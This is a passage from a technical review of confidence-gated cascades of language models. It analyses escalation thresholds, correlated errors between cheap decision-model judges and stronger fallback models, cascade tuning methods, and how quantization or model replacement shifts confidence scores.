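The proof ranks the questions from lowest to highest confidence and gives each a position r between 0 and 1. A gate that escalates the lowest-scoring share t of the questions escalates the question at position r whenever t is greater than r, which is true for a fraction 1 − r of all possible rates. Random escalation would escalate it half the time on average. The difference is 0.5 − r, which is positive for low-confidence questions and negative for high-confidence ones. The cascade gains this amount if only the fallback gets the question right, and loses it if only the first model does. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. Averaging over all questions and expressing the positions through AUROC gives the formula.

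Suppose the first model is right on 70% of questions, the fallback on 85%, and the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for the first model. The first term is

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.063

If the score carries no information about the fallback, AUROC₂ is 0.5, the second term disappears, and the average gain is 6.3 points. If the score predicts the fallback's correctness equally well, the second term is

0.85 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.038

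and the gain drops to 2.5 points. The score is equally good at finding the first model's errors in both cases. In the second case, though, many of the low-scoring questions are ones that the fallback can't answer either.

The gain also depends on the fallback's accuracy, and would be only 0.7 points if that accuracy were 75% instead of 85%. When the fallback is almost always right, the second term is small regardless of the confidence score, which agrees with Jitkrittum and colleagues' result for a fallback of constant accuracy.

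On very hard benchmarks the gain can be negative. If the first model is right on 20% of questions and the fallback on 40%, and the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for both, the terms are 0.048 and 0.072. The gate then does 2.4 points worse than random escalation, because the questions with the lowest scores are ones that neither model can answer. SimpleQA is close to this situation, since GPT-4o, the most accurate of the eight models, got only 38% of the questions right.

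The identity compares gates at equal escalation rates, but gates with equal rates can differ in cost because the fallback may write longer answers to difficult questions. The identity also averages over all rates, including ones no operator would choose, so a gate can do better or worse than the average at a particular threshold.

### Knowing one's own errors and knowing what is hard

If this explanation is right, two scores with the same AUROC should produce different cascades when their information comes from different sources. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores built from the known right and wrong answers. Every score had an AUROC of about 0.90 for its own model, well above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real scores at the first stage. In one version, the signal came only from whether the score's own model was right. In the other, as much of the signal as possible (70% to 87%) came from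 the question's difficulty, measured as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. The rest of each score was noise.

In this table, the number before each arrow is for scores based on the model's own errors, and the number after it is for scores based mostly on shared difficulty. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | AUROC for later answer | Gain over random escalation | Gain from allowing a third model |
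|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | +0.81 → −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | +1.07 → −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | +0.44 → −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | +0.57 → −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

Adding a third model helped on four benchmarks when the confidence scores were based on each model's own errors, and again in five repetitions with fresh random noise. It helped on none when the scores were based mostly on shared difficulty. With those scores, the gate was slightly worse than random escalation on three benchmarks, even though its AUROC was 0.90.

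These simulations use the correct answers, so they can't show what a real score could achieve. The shared-difficulty version also made different models' scores much more alike, which may by itself have reduced the value of a third model. Bouchard says the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Other experiments support the idea that the hardest questions aren't the best ones to escalate. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 14B, on questions in four bands of difficulty. On MMLU, GPT-5.4 was better by 47 percentage points in the hardest band, 77 in the next, and 40 in the one after that. In the easiest band, the small models got everything right, so escalation couldn't help, and it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The pattern was the same on a set of mathematics competition problems. The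 two hardest MMLU bands contained only 15 questions each, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, suggest a check for whether a confidence score merely tracks question difficulty. They tested semantic entropy, a version of sample agreement that measures how much the small model's answers vary in meaning. It seemed to work well on invented arithmetic problems, but a formula using only the number of digits and operations in the question did equally well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy passed the check. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and beat random escalation by up to nine points at the same cost. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, escalation was the wrong remedy because both models lacked the facts.

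Pishehvar and colleagues also argue that difficulty alone poorly predicts the benefit of escalation, because the benefit peaks at medium difficulty. On GSM8K, the number of reasoning steps in the reference solution predicted the benefit with an AUROC of 0.522, which is near chance. This is weak evidence for a peak, because a version of the measure that could have captured one scored 0.499. The number of steps may be a poor measure of difficulty for these models.

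Escalating more questions can also reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests cascades of models that look for false statements in generated text. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge escalated 20% to 30% of the items. For another type, escalation reduced accuracy at every rate tested. The most accurate judge came first in these cascades, so low-confidence items went to judges that were less accurate overall, much like the photos sent to the dog specialist.

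### Training a score to predict the benefit

One remedy is to train a score to predict p₂ − p₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on labelled examples and gave each example a target of +1 if only the fallback was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 otherwise. A small neural network learned to predict this target from the first model's output probabilities, so the decision didn't require running the fallback. This score did better than plain confidence with the specialist fallback, the noisy labels and the distribution shift, but gave little or no advantage when both models were good generalists. The network could also overfit badly. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog photos, its strengths were harder to predict, and the network fit the training examples but did not do well on new ones.

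Bouchard's results for language models are similarly mixed. Two of the trained scores used an embedding of the prompt and the answer. Training them to predict the benefit of escalation, rather than whether the current model was correct, raised the gain from two-model cascades by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made no difference on MMLU. For the scores that used token probabilities, the same change raised the gain by at most 0.6 points. On MMLU and SimpleQA, neither score trained to predict the benefit beat a simple average of the model's certainty over the tokens, which needs no training.

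Longer cascades made the overfitting worse because each pair of models needs its own predictor. With the embedding score, allowing a third model reduced accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and allowing five models reduced it by 4.5 points on SimpleQA. The token-probability version, however, produced the experiment's largest gain from a third model, the 0.43 points on TriviaQA mentioned above.

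The benefit is hard to predict partly because it depends on the details of individual questions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods for choosing a model from the question alone, before any model has answered. Most reached similar accuracy, far below what a perfect choice of model would achieve. They picked up broad differences between the models but had trouble predicting which one would succeed on a particular hard question. On one benchmark, more training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning added an average of only 1.24 points. A cascade has an advantage because its gate can also use the first model's answer, which is the kind of evidence the paper suggests adding.

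Some of the apparent benefit of choosing the right model for each task may be luck, which no score can predict. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the best single model fixed 76.8% of software issues, while 86.8% were fixed by at least one of seven models. An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so trying seven models also gives seven chances to succeed. The 10-point gap was no larger than chance would produce if no model had particular strengths. Sending every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points, which the paper attributes to the extra attempt. To get that gain, an operator would have to know which attempts had failed, and a confidence gate can only estimate that.

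### Modelling the confidences together

Zellinger and Thomson took another approach, which leaves the scores' ranking alone and models how they move together. Unlike Ahuja's formula, it allows for the fallback making more errors on the questions that the gate sends it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, build their model in four steps:

1. They recalibrate each model's confidence separately.
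2. They fit a curve to the distribution of each model's scores, with separate allowance for ties at the extremes. Ties can be common: GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions.
3. They link each model's scores to the next model's with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together whatever their individual distributions. Theirs has one parameter, θ = 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.
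4. They assume that each model's confidence depends on earlier ones only through the model just before it. This lets them calculate the accuracy and cost of the whole cascade for any thresholds, and then search for the best ones.

The dependence between models can be strong. On MMLU, the confidence of the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters) had a rank correlation of 0.21 with that of the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.57 with that of the 70-billion-parameter model. These correlations give θ values of about 1.3 and 2.3, where 1 means independence. Confidence also tended to be more strongly correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, so models in a single-family cascade may be more likely to find the same questions difficult.

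Zellinger and Thomson tested their method on cascades of Llama models, using about 300 labelled questions per benchmark. For cascades of three or more models, average error over the range of costs was 4.3% lower than with Bayesian optimization, a general-purpose search method, and 2.0% lower than with a fine grid search, which tries every combination of a fixed set of thresholds. These reductions are relative. Average error was around 31% across all their cascades, so 4.3% is a little over one percentage point. With 30 or fewer labelled questions, the reductions grew to 10.2% and 5.6%, because the copula needs only one number for each neighbouring pair of models.

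The method makes better use of scarce labels, but its advantage appears in longer cascades, and Bouchard found that these rarely beat a well-chosen pair of models. A two-model cascade has only one threshold to set, and Zellinger and Thomson themselves recommend a grid search for it.

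## A cheap judge and a fallback that make the same mistakes

A cascade gains little when the same questions are hard for both of its models. Pairing two models that work differently might help, since they may fail on different questions. Researchers have tested this idea with a recent type of cheap grading model, and the results were disappointing on one kind of task and better on another.

### Two kinds of judge

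Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade text against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a chatbot's reply is engaging, with a fixed set of ratings for each. The grades feed into benchmarks and can serve as rewards for training other models. These judges usually write out reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slow and costly at scale.

A decision model is a cheaper alternative. It receives the same text and criterion but returns only a probability for each permitted rating.

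In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, Jev (TypeSafe) and Decider (Perplexity), with three language models from their vendors' faster, cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge rated the same 5,003 items, each a text paired with one criterion. The items came in nine panels from seven public benchmarks. Two panels used yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, and the other seven mostly used ordered levels to rate essays, dialogue and chatbot replies. The correct answers came from human ratings, usually as a majority verdict or an average rounded to the nearest level.

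Jev looked like a good first stage for a cascade. Judging all nine panels cost about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. In 27 comparisons with them, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. Its confidence also predicted its errors to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the seven panels with ordered levels. The confidence is close to 0 when Jev spreads the probability evenly over the ratings and 1 when it puts all of it on a single rating.

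### Counting repeated errors

For each item that Jev got wrong, Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether the language models gave the same wrong answer. Some matches would occur even if the judges' errors were independent, particularly if all the judges tend to be strict, so the study needed a baseline.

One panel, with replies from a set of casual conversations called PersonaChat, shows how the baseline works. In each of its 12 most confident errors there, Jev rated a reply "Dull" when the human label was "Somewhat interesting" or "Interesting". If the label was "Somewhat interesting", the baseline chance that Gemini would repeat the error is its rate of answering "Dull" on other replies with that label, for the same criterion. The baseline therefore already allows for Gemini being harsh about this criterion in general. Adding these rates for the three language models and 12 errors gives 19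 expected repeats out of 36 verdicts, compared with 35 actual repeats.

The same calculation for Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels covers 84 errors and 252 language-model verdicts. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of those verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3%. For Decider's most confident errors, they repeated its answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

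Errors with low confidence were much less likely to repeat. On the PersonaChat panel, the pattern was as follows:

| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev's error rate | Errors repeated by language models | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 23 | 52.2% | 27.8% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 62 | 41.9% | 32.1% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 81 | 32.1% | 70.5% | 48.7% |
| 0.75 and above | 133 | 18.8% | 85.3% | 54.6% |

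Jev's errors become rarer as its confidence rises, as they should (third column). But the language models also make most of the errors that remain in the top confidence band, where a gate keeps Jev's answers. On all seven panels, the share of Jev's errors that the language models repeated was highest in that band, at 80.5% to 92.8%, and exceeded the baseline by the most there.

### Why the cascade gained so little

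A cascade and its fallback give identical answers on every escalated item, so any difference between them has to come from the items that the gate keeps:

cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = share kept × (first model's accuracy on kept items − fallback's accuracy on kept items)

On the PersonaChat panel, the best cascade used Gemini as its fallback and a threshold of 0.5. It escalated the 85 items in the top two rows of the table and kept Jev's answers on the other 214. Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 10 of the kept items, and the reverse was true on 6. The cascade therefore got four more of the 299 items right than Gemini alone, a gain of 1.3 percentage points that is well within what chance could produce. Jev made 51 errors on the kept items, and Gemini would have corrected only 6 of them.

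This was the largest gain on any panel with ordered levels. Over all nine panels, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.0 points in the main experiment and 2.7 points when the language models reasoned at high effort. Those figures are optimistic because Rao and Callison-Burch chose each threshold on the same items they used to score it. When they instead chose thresholds on half of the texts and tested them on the other half, cascades starting with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

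However, shared errors made the cascades cheap, because keeping Jev's answer loses nothing when the fallback would have repeated it. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade tuned to match the most accurate language model cost less than half as much as that model. Its accuracy on new texts ranged from 1.8 points below the model's to 1.2 points above.

Cascades that started with Decider had a different problem, because calling Decider alone often worked about as well. Decider can return either the most probable level or the probability-weighted average level, and one of these versions was the best single judge on six of the nine panels. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, these cascades gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge.

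The clearest example is ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, rated on five levels. Jev matched the human label on 13.4% of the items and the language models matched it on 14% to 30%, compared with 47.1% and 51.0% for Decider's two versions. Human raters agreed with one another 51.4% of the time. A cascade from Decider to Gemini as the fallback scored 17.4 points higher than Gemini alone but 3.7 points lower than Decider's better version alone. Perplexity's disclosures about Decider's training don't explain why it did so well on these essays.

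ELLIPSE is also the one panel where the language models did not repeat Decider's confident errors more than expected. They gave the same wrong level in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with a baseline of 19.5. The other 20 verdicts were also wrong, and were even further below the human label than Decider's answer. Over the whole panel, Gemini was right on 52.8% of the items that Decider got right, but on only 9.4% of those Decider got wrong. Counting identical wrong answers can therefore miss a shared failure when the scale has several levels.

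### Shared errors or bad labels

When every judge disagrees with the label in the same way, the label may be wrong. Six of the seven panels with ordered levels had several human raters per item. In those six, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. One doubtful label, not among those 72, was for an answer stating that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate, but Jev and all the language models rated it partially accurate. The language models' explanations included the fact that these televisions use the diodes as a backlight, so the lower rating is hard to call a mistake.

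Disagreement between raters can't fully explain the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 12 confident errors by Jev on the health panel. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of them, yet the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

Another explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the rubric doesn't state. The ELLIPSE raters were trained to judge essays by learners, whereas the models read only a description in which the top level means "native-like facility". Human raters put 36% of the items in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4% there. A second dialogue panel asks whether a reply uses a supplied fact, but some items contain no fact. The raters usually marked these replies as meeting the criterion, but the judges other than Decider usually didn't.

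If unstated conventions are the cause, a better fallback won't help much, because it will use the same incomplete rubric. Adding sample essays for each level might help. Rao and Callison-Burch propose this experiment but have not run it, and they inferred the likely conventions from the judges' errors, so the explanation is tentative. They also can't rule out shared training data as a cause, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, labelled some of the data used to train Decider.

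The independence baseline adjusts for the criterion and the human label but not for the particular text. A misleading text, a missing convention and a wrong label all raise agreement above the baseline, so the excess alone doesn't identify the cause.

### The same first model with a stronger fallback

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) got much better results when they paired Jev with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. In most of their cascade tests, the judge had to choose the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Jev chose correctly 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 93.1%. GPT-6 also chose wrongly on only 15 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong.

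The cascade judged each pair with Jev twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged each response's two probabilities. It used the larger average as its confidence. Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and tested it on held-out pairs. They also ran the cascade live on two new workloads, each with its own threshold.

| Test pairs | Jev | Cascade | GPT-6 | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
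|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new workloads (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench, a collection of mostly easier preference judgments, because each judge got some pairs right that the other missed. On the harder tests, it roughly matched GPT-6 but escalated most pairs.

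For the live test, Li and colleagues chose the threshold cautiously. They gave each of about 100 labelled pairs a score d of +1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They then took the lowest threshold that satisfied

average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of pairs. The subtraction allows for the small sample. On one workload, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the selection pairs, which an uncorrected rule would have accepted. The corrected estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so they used 0.95. In their simulations with about 100 labels, this correction reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

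With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the uncorrected rule set the threshold at 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set that threshold came from JudgeBench.

### Why the two studies differ

The fallbacks differed in how much they improved on Jev. In the rubric study, Jev was right on 51.1% of all items and the three language models on 50.1% to 57.3%. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was more than 14 points better than Jev and made only 24 errors, so it could have repeated at most 24 of Jev's 75. Their errors still weren't independent, because the two judges shared 15 errors when independent judges would have shared about 5 (75 × 24 / 350).

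The tasks also differ in how much extra reasoning helps to correct mistakes. It helps a judge check a proof or trace a program. A human who examined the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed sided with GPT-6 on 57 and Jev on one, and left the rest undecided. Extra reasoning helps less when a judge has to guess how a particular group of raters used the word "engaging".

The headline figures also cover different errors. The 15 out of 75 covers all of Jev's errors on JudgeBench, while the 96.0% covers only the most confident ones in the rubric study. Li and colleagues also found nearly complete overlap among Jev's most confident answers. Jev gave its answer a probability of 1 on 2,332 items across three benchmarks and was right on 97.8% of them, which leaves about 51 errors. GPT-6 was right or wrong together with Jev on all but two of these items, so it made nearly all of the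 same errors. Many of these errors may come from bad labels. On HaluEval, a fact-checking benchmark that supplied most of the items in the study, a human checked 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Li and colleagues compared the cascade mainly with its fallback, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch compared it with the best single judge they tested. The RewardBench gain disappears under the second comparison. On all 1,500 pairs, the cascade with a threshold of 0.9 scored 93.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 94.3%.

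### How to measure correlated errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. Researchers correct for this in several ways, and the choice of method affects how serious the overlap in errors appears.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. If a question has k options and the models pick wrong ones at random, they agree with probability 1/(k − 1). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their shared errors, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

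This measure excludes agreement that comes from both models being right, but it doesn't show how often both are wrong, which matters for a cascade. It can't be used for two-way choices like those in JudgeBench, where two wrong judges always agree. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Rao and Callison-Burch used a stricter baseline, which accounts for how often each judge gives each wrong answer.

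Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead measured agreement over all questions and subtracted what the models' accuracies would produce by chance. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same quantity, calculated as if each model always gave the right option its average probability for correct answers and split the rest evenly among the wrong ones. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

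The JudgeBench counts provide an example if each judge's chosen answer is treated as having a probability of 1. Jev and GPT-6 were both right on 266 pairs and both wrong on 15, so observed agreement is 281/350, or 0.803. Chance agreement is 0.786 × 0.931 + 0.214 × 0.069, or 0.747. This gives

κ = (0.803 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.22

The maximum here is 0.43, not 1, because two judges with such different accuracies can't agree completely. By this measure, their errors overlap substantially, even though GPT-6 corrects four fifths of Jev's mistakes. CAPA measures how similar two models are, and a cascade of similar models can still do well if one is much more accurate.

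Both studies found that errors became more alike as models improved. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the 71-model leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, up from 60% for average models. Part of this increase may come from the questions. Strong models rarely miss the same question unless it has a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key, and either would lead them to the same answer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which measures agreement on all questions and so doesn't select for hard ones in this way.

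One of the most striking figures comes from a much weaker measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, and Spiro concluded that the models act like a single forecaster with some noise added.

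But this calculation doesn't correct for accuracy or for the fact that both errors are measured against the same outcome. If one forecaster always said 30% and another always said 70%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, because a yes outcome lowers both errors by the same amount. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier literature, not from people answering these questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

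### Another vendor, a higher tier or a jury

Changing vendors did little to reduce shared errors in the rubric study, where the language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated 81, 80 and 81 of Jev's 84 most confident errors. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, sharing a vendor raised agreement on errors by about 2 points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. Choosing an unrelated model removes that extra agreement, but most of the agreement remains.

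A more expensive model from the same vendor didn't help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three language models with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. No cascade with these fallbacks beat the best single judge from either tier by more than 1.7 points. However, the higher-tier models weren't reliably more accurate, and two of them were older than the cheaper models they replaced. A higher price therefore doesn't guarantee a better fallback, but how a model like GPT-6 would do on these rubrics remains open. Asking the original models to reason harder raised their repeat rate slightly, to 97.2%.

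A jury takes the majority or middle rating from several judges, so it cancels errors only when the judges make different ones. On 82 of Jev's 84 confident errors, the middle rating of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer. No jury was significantly more accurate than its best judge. The judges did differ on other items. On the ordered criteria in the PersonaChat panel, at least one of four judges was right on 76% of the items, compared with 60.6% for the best judge alone. Some of that difference comes from having four chances to be right by luck, and neither voting nor Jev's confidence could reliably identify which judge was right.

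Language models, including juries of them, are also poor at checking for shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models looked better than they were, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. An operator therefore needs reliable human labels to find out whether a fallback corrects the first model's mistakes.

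Combining decision models with one another has worked better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tested cascades built from five such models from different providers. For three of five types of false or unsupported statement, the best cascade beat its strongest member by 1.9 to 3.3 points in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on texts with and without the error. These cascades cost 1% to 3% as much as the language model GPT-6 Sol. Choosing the escalation rates on separate data lowered the scores by at most about half a point.

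For statements that conflicted with a source document, Decider answered first and passed its least confident items to Jev. Each scored about 82.6% alone, and together they scored 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6 Sol. Majority voting among three models did worse than the strongest of them alone, because two weaker judges could outvote a better one even when it was confident.

The cascade brought little or no benefit for some types of error. On violated instructions, the best cascade scored only 0.7 points higher than Decider alone and remained 7.1 points behind GPT-6 Sol. On contradictions within a text, it did no better than Decider alone.

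## A threshold kept after the model is replaced, compressed or retrained

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally shows its user a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. At every pause, a small model scores from 0 to 1 whether a hint is needed, and a gate shows one if the score reaches a threshold. The test covered 28,058 pauses, of which 12% needed a hint.

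A hint at the wrong moment interrupts the conversation, so an operator might allow false alarms at no more than 2% of the pauses that need no hint. The threshold that meets this budget depended heavily on the model:

| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | F1 at that threshold | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 80.3 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 78.8 | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 75.8 | 0.081 |
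| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 75.5 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 73.0 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 65.1 | 0.076 |

F1 combines precision, the share of hints that were needed, with recall, the share of needed hints that the gate gave. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.68, Llama-3.2-1B gave about 2,500 of the 3,356 needed hints and about 490 unneeded ones. Its recall was 0.74 and its precision 0.83, for an F1 of 0.79.

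The highest threshold in the table is 3.5 times the lowest. If a developer replaced Gemma-3-270M with Llama-3.2-1B and kept the threshold of 0.205, the gate would give more than 2,400 unneeded hints, because Llama already reaches a 10% false-alarm rate at 0.36. The opposite swap would make the gate miss many hints the user needed. In the worst case Talukder and Haque report, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 F1 points at another model's threshold.

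A model's quality and architecture don't predict the right threshold. SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-1B reached similar F1 scores (78 and 76) at their own best thresholds, but the 2% budget required a threshold of 0.725 for one and 0.355 for the other. RoBERTa-large needed 0.64 after one training procedure and 0.82 after another. It also ranked the pauses best of the six but had by far the worst calibration, so switching to the model that ranks best can put the confidence scores on a very different scale.

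A language model wrote the dialogues and labeled which pauses needed a hint, so the study doesn't show that people would want these hints. That matters less for comparing thresholds, because all six models were evaluated against the same labels.

### How a small shift moves many questions

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions in a cascade with a threshold of 0.80. Of its answers, 200 score below 0.80, 300 score between 0.80 and 0.85, and 500 score higher. The gate escalates the lowest 200.

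An update then lowers every score by 0.05 without changing any answer. The ranking stays the same, but the 300 answers just above the threshold are now below it, so the gate escalates 500 questions instead of 200. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the fallback, the cascade's cost rises from 30% to 60% of the cost of using the fallback for everything. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 restores every earlier decision.

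An upward shift in scores is harder to notice than a downward one. If every score rose by 0.05, the gate would accept some answers it used to escalate. The bill would fall, but the errors among those answers would no longer reach the fallback.

### Compression can leave confidence unchanged while accuracy falls

Operators often compress a model by quantization, which stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the model needs much less memory but computes with rounded weights.

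Two studies seem to disagree about how quantization affects confidence. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ, which rounds the weights layer by layer and uses sample texts to limit the resulting error. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. At 4 bits, all four gave less probability to the true answer, and LLaMA's average fell from 56.8% to 53.7%.

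Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two much smaller models on four multiple-choice benchmarks and found almost no change in confidence:

| | Qwen3-0.6B, 8 bits | Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | Qwen3-1.7B, 8 bits | Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| Accuracy | 0.487 | 0.351 | 0.670 | 0.618 |
| ECE | 0.183 | 0.332 | 0.240 | 0.284 |
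| AUROC | 0.683 | 0.560 | 0.778 | 0.750 |

Proskurina and colleagues' figure is the average probability of the *true* answer, whether or not the model chose it, while Khan and colleagues' figure is the average probability of the *chosen* answer. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, and compression swaps the two values, confidence in the true answer drops from 0.7 to 0.3 but confidence in the chosen answer stays at 0.7.

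A gate can use only the chosen answer's score, because the system has no access to the correct answer. The studies agree when compared on that score. LLaMA's confidence in its chosen answers fell from 96.8% to 96.5%, and was still about 95% when those answers were wrong.

An operator who monitored only average confidence would therefore miss the damage to Qwen3-0.6B, even though its error rate rose from 51% to 65%. A new threshold wouldn't help much either, because after compression the model's confidence barely ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, which is close to guessing. The 4-bit model also chose the option in position A 78% of the time, even though the right answer appeared equally often in every position.

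Averaging the model's probabilities over four orders of the options cancels much of that preference. It raised the 4-bit model's accuracy to 0.477 and its AUROC to 0.658, and cut its ECE to 0.087. But four passes at 4 bits read slightly more data than one pass of the original 16-bit model, so averaging cancels the saving in computation, though not in memory. Keeping 6 bits would have avoided the problem, since neither model lost accuracy at that precision. Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest form of rounding, and better methods do less harm at 4 bits.

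Compression usually affects larger models less. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared five models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters at 4, 8 and 16 bits and found mostly minor changes in confidence and calibration. At 4 bits, however, Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% on a test of toxic language and by 11% on questions about everyday physics. Calibration sometimes improved. These averages can hide large changes on individual questions.

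Choosing a separate threshold for each subject carries its own risk. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B at about 5 bits and at 16 bits on the same 3,000 trivia questions. AUROC changed by at most 0.04 in each of four subjects, and the subjects kept the same order. But arts questions ranked worst in one version and best in the other on the M-ratio, which adjusts the information in the confidence score for how well the model answers. A developer using the M-ratio to decide which subject needed attention would have reached a different conclusion with each version. The stable AUROC order is modest evidence, since four subjects would keep the same order by chance one time in 24.

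### Compressing a model without moving its scores

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, try to prevent compression from shifting a model's confidence instead of correcting the shift afterwards. In their example, a model's probabilities for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05 after compression. The answer is the same, so accuracy would not change, but a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would now keep an answer that it used to escalate.

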